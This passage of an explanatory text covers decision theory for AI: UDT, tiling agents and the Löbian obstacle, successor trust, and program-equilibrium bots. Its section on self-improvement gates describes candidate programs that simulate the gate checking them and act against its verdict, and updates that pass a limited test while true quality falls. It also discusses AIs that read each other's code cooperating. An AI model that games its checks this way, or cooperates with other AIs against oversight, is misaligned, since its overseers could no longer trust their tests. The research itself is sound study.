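3. Copy 2 runs the same program, reasons in the same way, and also takes A. They get nothing.

The copies want the same thing and know everything about each other. They fail because each chooses one response at a time, and whether a response is good depends on the other response.

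UDT 1.0 can avoid this failure. *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) formalizes the theory using a "mathematical intuition" that takes an input and an output and returns probabilities for how the world's programs will run. The definition doesn't require this intuition to treat the copies symmetrically. If it happened to imply that A wins for copy 1 and loses for copy 2, and the reverse for B, the copies would choose correctly and collect their $20. But such an intuition would already include which copy takes which option, and UDT 1.0 doesn't explain where the intuition comes from.

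A second example, from Demski and colleagues, shows the same fault without any tie. Someone offers an agent a red button and a green button, lets it press one, and erases its memory of doing so. She then tells it that this is the second time and has it choose again. It knows the payments from the start:

| | Other press is green | Other press is red |
|---|---|---|
| **This press is green** | $10 | $0 |
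| **This press is red** | $0 | $5 |

Let r be the probability the agent assigns to its other instance pressing red. Pressing red is then worth 5r and pressing green 10(1 − r), so UDT 1.0 presses red if r exceeds 2/3. If r exceeds 2/3 on both occasions, the agent presses red twice and gets $5 instead of the $10 it would get for pressing green twice. It was right to expect red from its other instance, so it has no prediction error to learn from. The problem arises because the agent is told when it is on its second turn. If both occasions looked exactly alike, UDT 1.0 would choose a single response for both and press green each time.

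Two green presses are a Nash equilibrium, and so are two red presses. *UDT1.01*, the first in a series of posts about turning UDT into a workable algorithm, describes the versions of an agent in different situations as players in one large game, all with the same utility function. Such a game can still have equilibria that are bad for every player. UDT 1.0 has each player choose as though the others were deciding independently.

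### Choosing the whole policy at once

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, is to choose all the responses together:

π\* = argmax<sub>π</sub> E<sub>p</sub>( u | π\* = π )

A *policy* π is a complete list of responses, one for every possible observation. The agent finds the best policy first, and only then looks up what it prescribes for the observation it actually has. For the numbered copies there are four policies:

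| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The copies still have to break a tie, but now it is between the two best policies, and both work. They go through the list in the same order, so they settle on the same policy. If that is the third, copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B. In the button case, the policy "green both times" is worth $10 and beats the other three, whatever the agent believes about its habits.

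Searching through every policy is difficult because there are so many. *UDT1.01* considers an agent that receives one of |O| observations at each of n steps and can respond with one of |A| actions. The agent needs a response to every sequence of observations it might have received, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with n. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of sequences, so the search takes roughly |A|<sup>|O|<sup>n</sup></sup> times as long as evaluating one policy.

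An agent with two possible observations and two possible actions has 7 observation sequences to plan for if it acts three times, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 policies. If it acts five times, it has 31 sequences and about 2.1 billion policies. If it acts ten times, the number of policies has 308 digits.

No search method avoids this in every case. *UDT1.01* points out that someone could always design an environment that rewards exactly one policy and punishes all the others. The agent could find that policy only by trying policies or by already knowing a great deal about the environment. A later post in the same series, also called *UDT1.01*, reports a way to reduce the search required under extra assumptions, but the search remains exponential. Demski and colleagues likewise regard UDT 1.1 as infeasible for powerful agents, which must do some fresh thinking in new situations. They prefer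 UDT 1.0, although their main results about self-modification must then assume that its separate choices fit together.

Dai tried another approach in January 2011, in a message he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. Under UDT2, the agent chooses a program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. Both numbered copies could turn into the program "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B" if each expects the other to make the same change. Dai thought this was a better starting point for studying bargaining, but he was not very happy with the idea by the time he reposted the message.

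### What the copies want

The copies discussed so far share one goal, and their only problem is coordination. Dai (2002) argued in a mailing-list message, seven years before UDT, that copies with the same preferences still need game theory because their decisions interact. The message also describes a case where the copies' goals differ, which he calls the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma.

Two prisoners, A and B, each get five years if both defect and one year if both cooperate. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. Neither remembers which prisoner he is, and each is equally likely to be A or B. Each still wants a short sentence for himself, whoever he turns out to be, so forgetting does not make them impartial. If the other man cooperates, defecting cuts his own sentence from one year to three months whether he is A or B, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

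Dai concluded in 2002 that someone in the prisoner's dilemma is wrong to cooperate on the grounds that he is both prisoners at once. His argument holds the other prisoner's choice fixed, as causal decision theory (CDT) does. But functional decision theory (FDT) recommends cooperating if the two prisoners run the same program on the same input. Dai's conclusion still holds for prisoners who are merely in the same situation, and forgetting who they are does not give them a common goal.

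Self-centred goals can change the right answer even when the copies must act alike. In a 2007 example from the reposted messages, a scientist scans a man's brain, destroying it, and runs the man as a program. The scientist rolls a fair ten-sided die and makes 90 more copies if it lands on 0. Every copy then has to guess whether the die landed on 0, and they all give the same answer because they are identical. If the answer is right, the scientist supports the man's family.

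Someone who counts copies would put the probability of 0 at 0.91, because across the ten equally likely results there are 91 copies in the world where it landed on 0 and a total of 9 in the other worlds. Dai would still answer "no", since that helps the family nine times in ten. Now suppose the prize is a pleasant afternoon for each copy that answers correctly. Answering "yes" produces 91 pleasant afternoons one time in ten, or 9.1 on average, while "no" produces 0.9. Someone who cares about the family should say "no", but a copy that hopes to enjoy the afternoon has reason to say "yes".

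Stuart Armstrong developed Anthropic Decision Theory for problems of this type ("anthropic" here refers to reasoning from the fact that one exists as a particular observer). The theory starts with identical agents and then extends to agents that are not identical. Armstrong claims only that agents who follow it can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

Unequal rewards add a conflict to the numbered copies' problem. Suppose that when they choose differently, the one that chooses A gets $15 and the one that chooses B gets $5. Copies that want the largest total don't mind who chooses A, but if each wants money for itself, each will want to be the one that chooses A once it has read its number. If both insist on A, they get nothing. An updateless copy doesn't insist, because it still values the policies as it did before the numbering, when it had an equal chance of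 either role and both successful policies were worth $10 to it.

Counterfactual mugging has a similar structure. *UDT1.01* observes that if each version of an agent updated on what it saw, it would care only about its own branch of events, and the versions would have different utility functions. The version that sees heads would have no reason to give up $10 so that the version that sees tails can have $100. Demski and colleagues compare UDT to a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of all her possible selves. UDT has all the versions use the prior, which gives them a common goal and turns their conflict into a coordination problem.

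Whether copies of an AI share a goal depends largely on how its designers write that goal. If the utility function measures the area of forest on Earth, every copy tries to increase the same quantity. If it measures the number in the AI's own reward counter, each copy tries to raise its own counter, even though their code is identical. The goal in the 2004 plan was of the first kind, since it concerned what happens to humanity. Copies of that AI could have failed to coordinate, but their goals would not have conflicted.

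### The theory of teams

Economists had a theory of such groups long before UDT. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner define a team as people who share one goal but have different information and make separate decisions. In a shipping company, for instance, one manager may know the state of the docks and another the orders coming in. The theory is used to find the best set of decision rules, where a rule specifies what a member should do for each thing she might learn. UDT 1.1 solves the same problem, with copies in place of members and policies in place of rules.

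Team theorists also call a set of rules person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the team's payoff by changing only her own rule. Such a set isn't always the best one. Pressing red both times is person-by-person optimal, but pressing green both times is better. Radner showed that, broadly, a person-by-person optimal set is also the best one when the payoff is a smooth, concave function of the members' actions, like a hill with a single summit. A team with that kind of payoff can find the best set by improving one rule at a time. *UDT1.01* proposes something similar for AI: an algorithm that finds a good local optimum, with assumptions about the environment that rule out the worst cases.

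A human team can meet beforehand, or have a manager write the rules. The copies have to work out the rules separately, and they can rely on reaching the same ones only because they run the same code. Programs written by different people might reach different rules, even if the programs have the same goal.

Counterfactual mugging fits the theory of teams if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent and showing it a coin that has landed heads. The copy is then another member of the team, and its answer is an action. Without the copy, the problem doesn't seem to fit, because a team's payoff depends on what its members do, and here the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads. An agent that sees heads can't tell whether it is the copy, whose answer earns $100, or the original, which is about to lose $10.

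## Why must an AI treat its own successor as another agent?

The AI in the institute's plan was supposed to write a better successor and leave later decisions to it. Unlike a copy, the successor would run different code and think better than the AI that wrote it, so each version would have to decide whether to trust the next. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff took up this problem in a draft called *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, treating self-modification as a special case of agents constructing other agents with similar preferences. Whether an AI edits its own code or builds a second machine, it has to judge what the new program will do.

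A *successor* is any system that an agent builds or turns itself into and leaves later decisions to. A property of the agent *tiles* if it persists from each version to the next because no version chooses to change it, as a pattern repeats across a tiled floor. The institute wanted the AI's goal to tile through a long series of rewrites, over which small risks add up. If each rewrite had a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would survive 1,000 rewrites only about 37 per cent of the time. One response is to study agents that act only on mathematical proof, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff began there.

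### Accepting only provably good successors

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) shows the difficulty with a toy problem adapted from another LessWrong user. Someone either offers a program chocolate, or shows it another program's source code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants the program to take the chocolate, which stands for whatever the designer wants to preserve, and to accept a broad range of successors. But every program in every chain of successors must also take the chocolate.

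Call a program *good* if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. (Because this definition refers to itself, Payor replaces it with one about chains. Take any finite chain of programs that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next. X is good if every program in every such chain takes the chocolate.)

A program called Prover takes the chocolate, and it accepts a program Y if it can find a proof that Y is good. Its proofs start from a fixed set of axioms, T, which includes ordinary arithmetic.

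Prover will accept a program that takes the chocolate and turns down every successor, because the proof is easy, but that chain stops after one step. To keep going, Prover needs successors that can accept successors of their own, and the natural candidate is an exact copy of itself. It accepts the copy only if it can prove that Prover is good. Prover certainly takes the chocolate, so what remains is to prove that it accepts only good successors. Since it accepts Y whenever T proves that Y is good, T would have to prove the following for every program Y:

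*If T proves that Y is good, then Y is good.*

Anyone who trusts T believes this, and Prover relies on it whenever it accepts a successor. But T cannot prove it for every Y unless T is inconsistent.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the theorem behind this in 1955. Löb's theorem is that if T proves □P → P, where □P means "T proves P", then T proves P. So T can't prove that a proof of P in T would be reliable unless it can also prove P.

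Suppose Y is a program that refuses chocolate, and let P be the statement that Y is good. T proves that P is false, because T can derive what Y does when offered chocolate. If T also proved □P → P, then by Löb's theorem it would prove P and contradict itself. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove that Prover is good, and Prover rejects its own copy.

The proof of the theorem uses three facts about provability:

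- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can verify a proof step by step.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because joining a proof of A to a proof of A → B gives a proof of B.
- T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact stated within T.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself, built by Kurt Gödel's method so that T proves L equivalent to □L → P. Roughly, L means "if T proves this sentence, then P". Now suppose T proves □P → P.

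1. By the choice of L, T proves L → (□L → P).
2. The first two facts turn this into □L → (□□L → □P).
3. T also proves □L → □□L, by the third fact, so it proves □L → □P.
4. Since T proves □P → P, it proves □L → P.
5. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore proves □L.
6. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

When P is "0 = 1", the theorem shows that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

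In the 2013 draft, a parent AI takes an action only after proving that the action serves the goal, and its offspring follow the same rule. To approve the offspring in general, without checking each action they might take, the parent has to prove that whatever the offspring prove is true. It can't, and this failure is usually called the Löbian obstacle, both in the draft and in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*. An AI with this rule would refuse to hand over to an exact copy of itself, although it has no reason to think the copy is less reliable.

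### Trust that runs out

A parent can trust offspring that use weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. A version of Prover that uses T₁ can prove that a version using T₀ is good, because T₁ includes the principle that T₀ lacks.

An AI that starts with T₅ can therefore hand over to one with T₄, which can hand over to one with T₃, and so on. After five handovers, the AI has T₀, and the series contains no weaker theory to pass on. Starting higher in the series allows more handovers, but still only a finite number. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, even though the process is supposed to produce better thinkers.

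One workaround in the draft, Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, gives parent and child the same axioms. These include a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. An agent has to prove only that its action will keep things safe for κ steps, rather than for ever. The axioms also include a weakened principle of trust. Roughly, if κ is above zero and the system proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1.

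Suppose the parent builds a child that uses the same system. The child acts only if it proves that things will stay safe for κ steps, and from this the parent can conclude that they will stay safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. The handover itself takes one step, so the parent can prove safety for the κ steps it needs. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the principle lets the parent conclude only a slightly weaker statement than the one the child proved. Although a designer can see that the argument works for any κ, and therefore that things will stay safe indefinitely, the agent can prove safety only for a finite number of steps, so it cannot use this method for a goal with no deadline.

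Payor instead changes the definition of a good program. Under the new definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is good in the same sense. A new Prover accepts Y when T proves that Y is good in this sense. For it to accept its own copy, T has to prove that whenever T proves Y good, T proves Y good. That is trivially true, so the new Prover accepts the copy. It also accepts the old Prover and every successor the old Prover would have accepted.

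T still proves only that each later program will come with its own proof, not that every one will take the chocolate. Someone who trusts T can infer the rest step by step. The first successor has a proof, so it takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that have proofs, and those programs do the same. The program cannot make these inferences itself, so the designer has to be the one who trusts T.

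Payor credits the idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier and calls his version brittle, since it depends on each successor searching for proofs exactly as the definition specifies. For example, the new Prover rejects a program that accepts Y after proving only that a proof of Y's goodness exists, even though this program is just as safe if T is reliable.

### Successors that nobody can predict

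The Löbian obstacle would disappear if the parent could foresee every decision of its offspring, because it could then check each one. But a parent that could do this would gain little from a smarter successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned this point into a requirement, the Vingean principle, named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who argued that people could not foresee what a much smarter mind would do. Demski and colleagues state the principle as a condition on any tiling result, which must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do and must base its trust on more abstract reasoning about the successor's properties.

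People often trust one another in this way. A woman who hires a grandmaster to play chess for her cannot predict his moves. If she could, she could play them herself. She can still expect him to win, because she knows he wants to win and chooses moves well.

An AI that hands over to a better version of itself has to think about the successor as it would about any other agent, by asking what the successor wants, what it will know and how it decides. This is true even when the two share the same goal, because the original AI's choice still rests on a prediction of what the successor will do, and their separate decisions have to fit together.

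### Trust without proof

The Löbian obstacle concerns agents that require proof. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents tile. An agent that maximizes expected utility can leave its successor alone if it expects that to be at least as good as changing it, even without a guarantee that the successor is always right.

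Demski lost interest in the Löbian approach for this reason. He thought probabilistic results could be strong enough, and that their solutions looked much less suspicious than the devices logicians had used to get around Löb's theorem. He also thought expected utility better described how agents act. He would prove that the whole system has certain properties and keeps them, rather than have the AI prove that each action is safe. He would make the proof's assumptions as reasonable as possible, then examine what happens when they are slightly wrong.

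Payor is less convinced that probability is needed. A commenter on his post suggested that an agent could accept successors on strong evidence and allow a smaller risk at each generation. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every time, the total risk over an endless chain stays below 1 in 500. Payor replied that the agent would still need some reason to trust the probabilities. He expects that logic can also achieve anything probabilistic reasoning can achieve here, once someone supplies the missing pieces.

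Demski and colleagues divide an agent into *agent-moments*, each of which makes a single decision. One agent-moment, the *trustor*, trusts another, the *trustee*, if it would not prefer to modify the trustee given the chance. This trust can depend on which modifications are available. A set of properties *tiles* if earlier moments of an agent trust later ones, even when the available modifications could remove those properties.

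The trustor and trustee can be different agents. If people are the trustor and an AI is the trustee, the question is whether they would have reason to wish they had built it differently. If the AI is the trustor and people are the trustee, trust means the AI is content to let them act, for instance when they come to shut it down. So the definition treats an AI's future self the same way as any other agent the AI might trust.

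Their simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy at once. The theorem needs only one assumption, Policy Fairness, which says that the value of a policy depends only on the behaviour that results from it. This resembles Yudkowsky's condition for a fair test of a decision procedure.

Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. Suppose one policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron and then behave differently. Another has the robot pretend to use the iron, so that no observer could tell the difference, and then behave as the rewired robot would have. Both policies lead to the same behaviour, so they are equally good under Policy Fairness. The same substitution works for any self-modifying policy. An agent may still modify itself when it is indifferent, but it has no positive reason to do so.

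Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent settles all its decisions in one calculation, so no part of it has to trust another. The theorem avoids the problem of an unpredictable successor by assuming an agent that has already worked out everything it will ever do.

### Deciding one step at a time

UDT 1.0 does not fix its later responses in advance, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it pressed the red button twice for $5 instead of pressing the green button twice for $10.

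That failure gives it a reason to edit itself. Suppose that on its first turn the agent can also press green and rewrite itself to press green next time. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will otherwise press red on its second turn, its options have these values:

| Option on the first turn | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Press red | 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 |
| Press green | 0.1 × $10 = $1 |
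| Press green and rewrite itself | $10 |

The agent rewrites itself because it doesn't trust its later self to choose well, even though both want to get the money. UDT 1.0 therefore does not tile in this problem, meaning that an agent using it would not choose to keep using it.

Demski and colleagues have to exclude such cases to prove that UDT 1.0 tiles elsewhere. Their first theorem about UDT 1.0 adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each response in that policy must also look at least as good to the agent as its own response. The button problem breaks this condition because pressing green twice is the better policy, but pressing green now looks worse to the agent than pressing red.

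The proof replaces any edits in the agent's actual policy with the behaviour they lead to. Policy Fairness implies that the new policy is just as good. Policy Coordination then implies that each response in the new policy looks at least as good to the agent as what it actually does. None of these responses is an edit, so the agent cannot strictly prefer to make an edit.

Demski and colleagues object to their own theorem because it depends almost entirely on the assumption. The agent trusts itself because of what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", rather than learning to do so by examining how it makes decisions.

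Their main theorem replaces these two assumptions with five others, so that the agent has to reason about its own decision procedure:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each edit changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot install a further edit. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | An edit is worth the same as pretending to make it, on the supposition that the agent would give the new response anyway. |
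| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that whatever it does will be the output of the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know what that output will be. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair of responses. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the agent knows only that its other response will come from a search for the best pair, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew the best pair itself. |

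Suppose an agent is considering an edit now that would force a particular response later. The proof compares the edit with leaving the later response alone:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the edit is worth the same as pretending to make it now and giving the forced response later.
2. That pair of responses cannot be worth more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least as much from making the best ordinary choice now and later giving whichever response the search for the best pair would pick.
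4. By Action Coordination, that later response is also the one that looks best by itself.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is going to give that response anyway. The edit is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary choice available now.

The agent never has to find out what its later response will be, so this result comes much closer to the Vingean principle. It still depends on ruling out coordination failures. In the button problem, the best pair of presses is two greens, but an agent that expects to press red on the first turn will think red is best on the second, so Action Coordination fails. An earlier version of the theorem, in an appendix, makes the stronger assumption that the agent is certain learning one of its responses would never change which other response is best. The two numbered copies that had to choose different letters would violate this assumption,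 because each should choose B on learning that the other has chosen A.

### What the theorems leave out

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and list several weaknesses. They describe the limits on self-modification as severe, and think it should be possible to loosen them but not to drop them entirely for an agent that learns from experience. Such an agent could never observe the full consequences of a permanent edit to itself, so it could not learn whether such edits are good.

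Demski and colleagues also think Faith in Joint Argmax is too strong an assumption. An agent can know that it will choose the best available move without knowing how good that move will be. A chess player, for example, can be sure that she will look for the strongest reply to a surprising attack and still not know whether it will save the game. Yet the assumption requires the agent to value its future choice at least as highly as it would if it had already found the best move. The researchers admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle.

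The theorems also cover little of how an agent could become more capable by editing itself. They represent an edit as replacing some of the agent's responses with others. The agent could have given any of the new responses without editing itself, and it already calculates perfectly which available action its beliefs favour. A seed AI, by contrast, would rewrite itself because the new program might find good answers that the old one could not find in time. The theorems describe an agent that might tamper with its later choices, which is only part of what the institute needed to understand.

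A theory that covers agents that run out of time must handle what Demski and colleagues call computational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of calculations the agent hasn't finished. They start from *logical induction*, a method that researchers at MIRI and elsewhere developed in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them the longer it runs. These probabilities can be inconsistent, but no easily computed strategy can exploit the inconsistencies forever.

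This fits badly with UDT, which follows whichever policy the agent's prior rates best. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, including its beliefs about how much its later calculations are worth. An agent that committed to those beliefs might choose a policy of ignoring its later, better reasoning.

It is also unclear what counts as an observation. An agent that thinks for an hour without new data may still change its mind, so Demski and colleagues let the agent's policy depend on its full state of belief. But a complete description of the agent's beliefs tomorrow is far longer than any statement it can assign a probability to today. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to assign probabilities to such descriptions. Demski and colleagues conjecture that his method and a few further conditions would let UDT 1.0 work for agents with limited time, but they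 have not proved it.

### Candidates that react to the test

An AI could also test a proposed successor instead of proving anything about it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study systems in which one component proposes a change to an agent and another, the gate, accepts or rejects it. The gate might be a set of tests, an automated reviewer or a model trained to score answers, but it must always reach a verdict. Moser and colleagues ask whether any gate can accept every change that improves the agent and reject all others.

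They show that none can, even with a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let the current agent have a score of 0. Standard methods in the theory of computation make it possible to write a candidate that contains its own description, runs the gate on itself, and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

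- If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no improvement.
- If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has turned down an improvement.

Letting the gate use randomness doesn't help. Suppose it tosses coins and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time. Since it always finishes, another program can check every possible sequence of tosses and calculate the probability that the gate accepts. If that program accepts whenever the probability exceeds one half, it is a perfect gate that uses no randomness, which the argument has already ruled out.

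The candidate relates to the gate much as Newcomb's predictor relates to the chooser, because its behaviour depends on a simulation of the gate's decision. But the AI loses nothing by rejecting it, since the current agent scores 0 and the candidate would also have scored 0 under a gate that accepted it. A different gate could accept the same candidate safely and gain a point, though someone could write another candidate to defeat that gate too.

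The theorem also doesn't show that tiling is impossible. A gate that rejects every successor never accepts a bad one, and neither does Prover if its axioms are sound, but both reject some good successors. For an AI's goal to persist, the gate has to accept enough good successors for improvement to continue, but it doesn't have to accept them all.

Moser and colleagues also describe when a gate can succeed. If the list of candidates is finite and the gate runs each one for a limited time, it can try them all and find an improvement whenever there is one. This guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. They construct a chain of updates in which that score rises at every step while the true score falls. A gate that correctly checks each update against its limited test would approve the whole chain.

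## How can two programs that read each other's code cooperate?

An AI that can read its successor's code before handing over to it can also read the code of an AI that somebody else built. The two AIs may have different goals, which adds conflict to the problem of predicting another program. MIRI's researchers studied the simplest case, a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs.

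### Cooperating only with an identical program

In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

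Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. So two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

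This equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that both programs defect if one copy has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A designer could give the program a list of approved opponents, but she would have to know about them in advance. She could also have it run the opponent's code and copy the result, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

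### FairBot

FairBot looks for a proof instead of comparing code. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, which Barasz and colleagues call being *unexploitable*. They call cooperation *robust* if it does not require the two programs to have the same source code.

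Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This is hard to guess because each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches should fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

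Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. As before, □ means "there is a proof that".

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A. PA can prove both from the programs' code.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
3. Combining these steps, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
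4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed. The argument does not depend on the programs being alike, so it also covers FairBots written in different languages. They can even use different axioms, as long as both sets can prove every theorem of some common system strong enough for the argument.

It matters that FairBot requires a proof of cooperation. CupodBot instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the same four steps with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

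*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) left open what happens when FairBot plays CupodBot and both have the same limit on proof length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in one proof system, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof in that system into another proof of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite moves against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

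### The theorem that blocked self-trust

Löb's theorem kept an AI from approving its own copy because the AI needed □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) for a whole class of statements, some of them false. FairBots need it for only one statement, that both of them cooperate. Their code makes the implication true for that statement, since finding a proof of it causes them to cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable.

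Many of the same people worked on both problems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who wrote the tiling draft, also wrote *Robust Cooperation* with four others, including Fallenstein, who devised parametric polymorphism. The tiling draft's note on its 2012 and 2013 workshops lists several of the six, and *Robust Cooperation* came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Barasz and colleagues compare the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchanged source code to Newcomb's problem, and say philosophical alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired the work.

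A player who follows CDT has good reason to submit FairBot if the other player has submitted it too, because the other player's program will read hers after she submits it, so her choice causally affects its move. A program that ran CDT when choosing its own move would defect, because it could no longer influence what its opponent had read. The player is in the same position as the AI that edited itself before Newcomb's predictor read its code.

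### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets a payoff of 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out, which would spread the virus to her friends. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs can be written as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates and going out counts as cooperating with it, yet nobody would infect their friends for that reason.

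PrudentBot therefore makes two checks, and cooperates only if the opponent passes both:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The second check needs this axiom because a program like FairBot defects only when its search for a proof fails. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and the search would succeed. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the search fails.

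These are the results among the four programs, with the row program's payoff first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well against each of these opponents as any of the other three would. Two PrudentBots form a program equilibrium, and so do two FairBots. But two DefectBots also form one, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

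No program is best against every possible opponent. For example, TrollBot cooperates with a program only if PA can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot scores 2 against TrollBot and PrudentBot scores 1. Barasz and colleagues don't expect programs like TrollBot to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory definition of "best" that would exclude them.

### Working out who cooperates

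All four programs are *modal agents*. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent behaves towards it and towards certain simpler modal agents. The name comes from modal logic, one form of which uses □ to mean "provable". CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even when they provably always behave alike.

Barasz and colleagues showed that the result of any match between modal agents follows from the formulas that define them, and two of the researchers wrote a program to calculate it. A standard method from modal logic finds the agents' moves level by level. At level 0, every statement counts as provable. At each higher level, a statement counts as provable in PA if it was true at all the lower levels, and as provable in PA+1 if it was true at all of them except level 0. The moves eventually stop changing from one level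 to the next, and the programs make these final moves.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| **PrudentBot against FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

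In the second row, FairBot cooperates at level 0 because even the false statement "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable there. This is why PrudentBot needs PA+1 for its second check. With PA, the check would fail because of FairBot's cooperation at level 0, so PrudentBot would defect from level 1 onwards and FairBot would defect in return.

PrudentBot also needs to check how its opponent acts towards DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent considers only how opponents act towards itself, and PA shows that it cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Such an agent cannot tell the two opponents apart, because both provably cooperate with it.

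### Programs that can finish

FairBot as defined so far is not a working program, because no procedure can always determine whether a statement has a proof. A working version has to stop searching at some point. Critch's version checks every proof up to k characters long and defects if none shows that the opponent cooperates.

When k is very small, two of these programs defect because no useful proof fits within the limit. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches and used it to show that they cooperate once k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. PA can prove that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Critch's theorem then implies that PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

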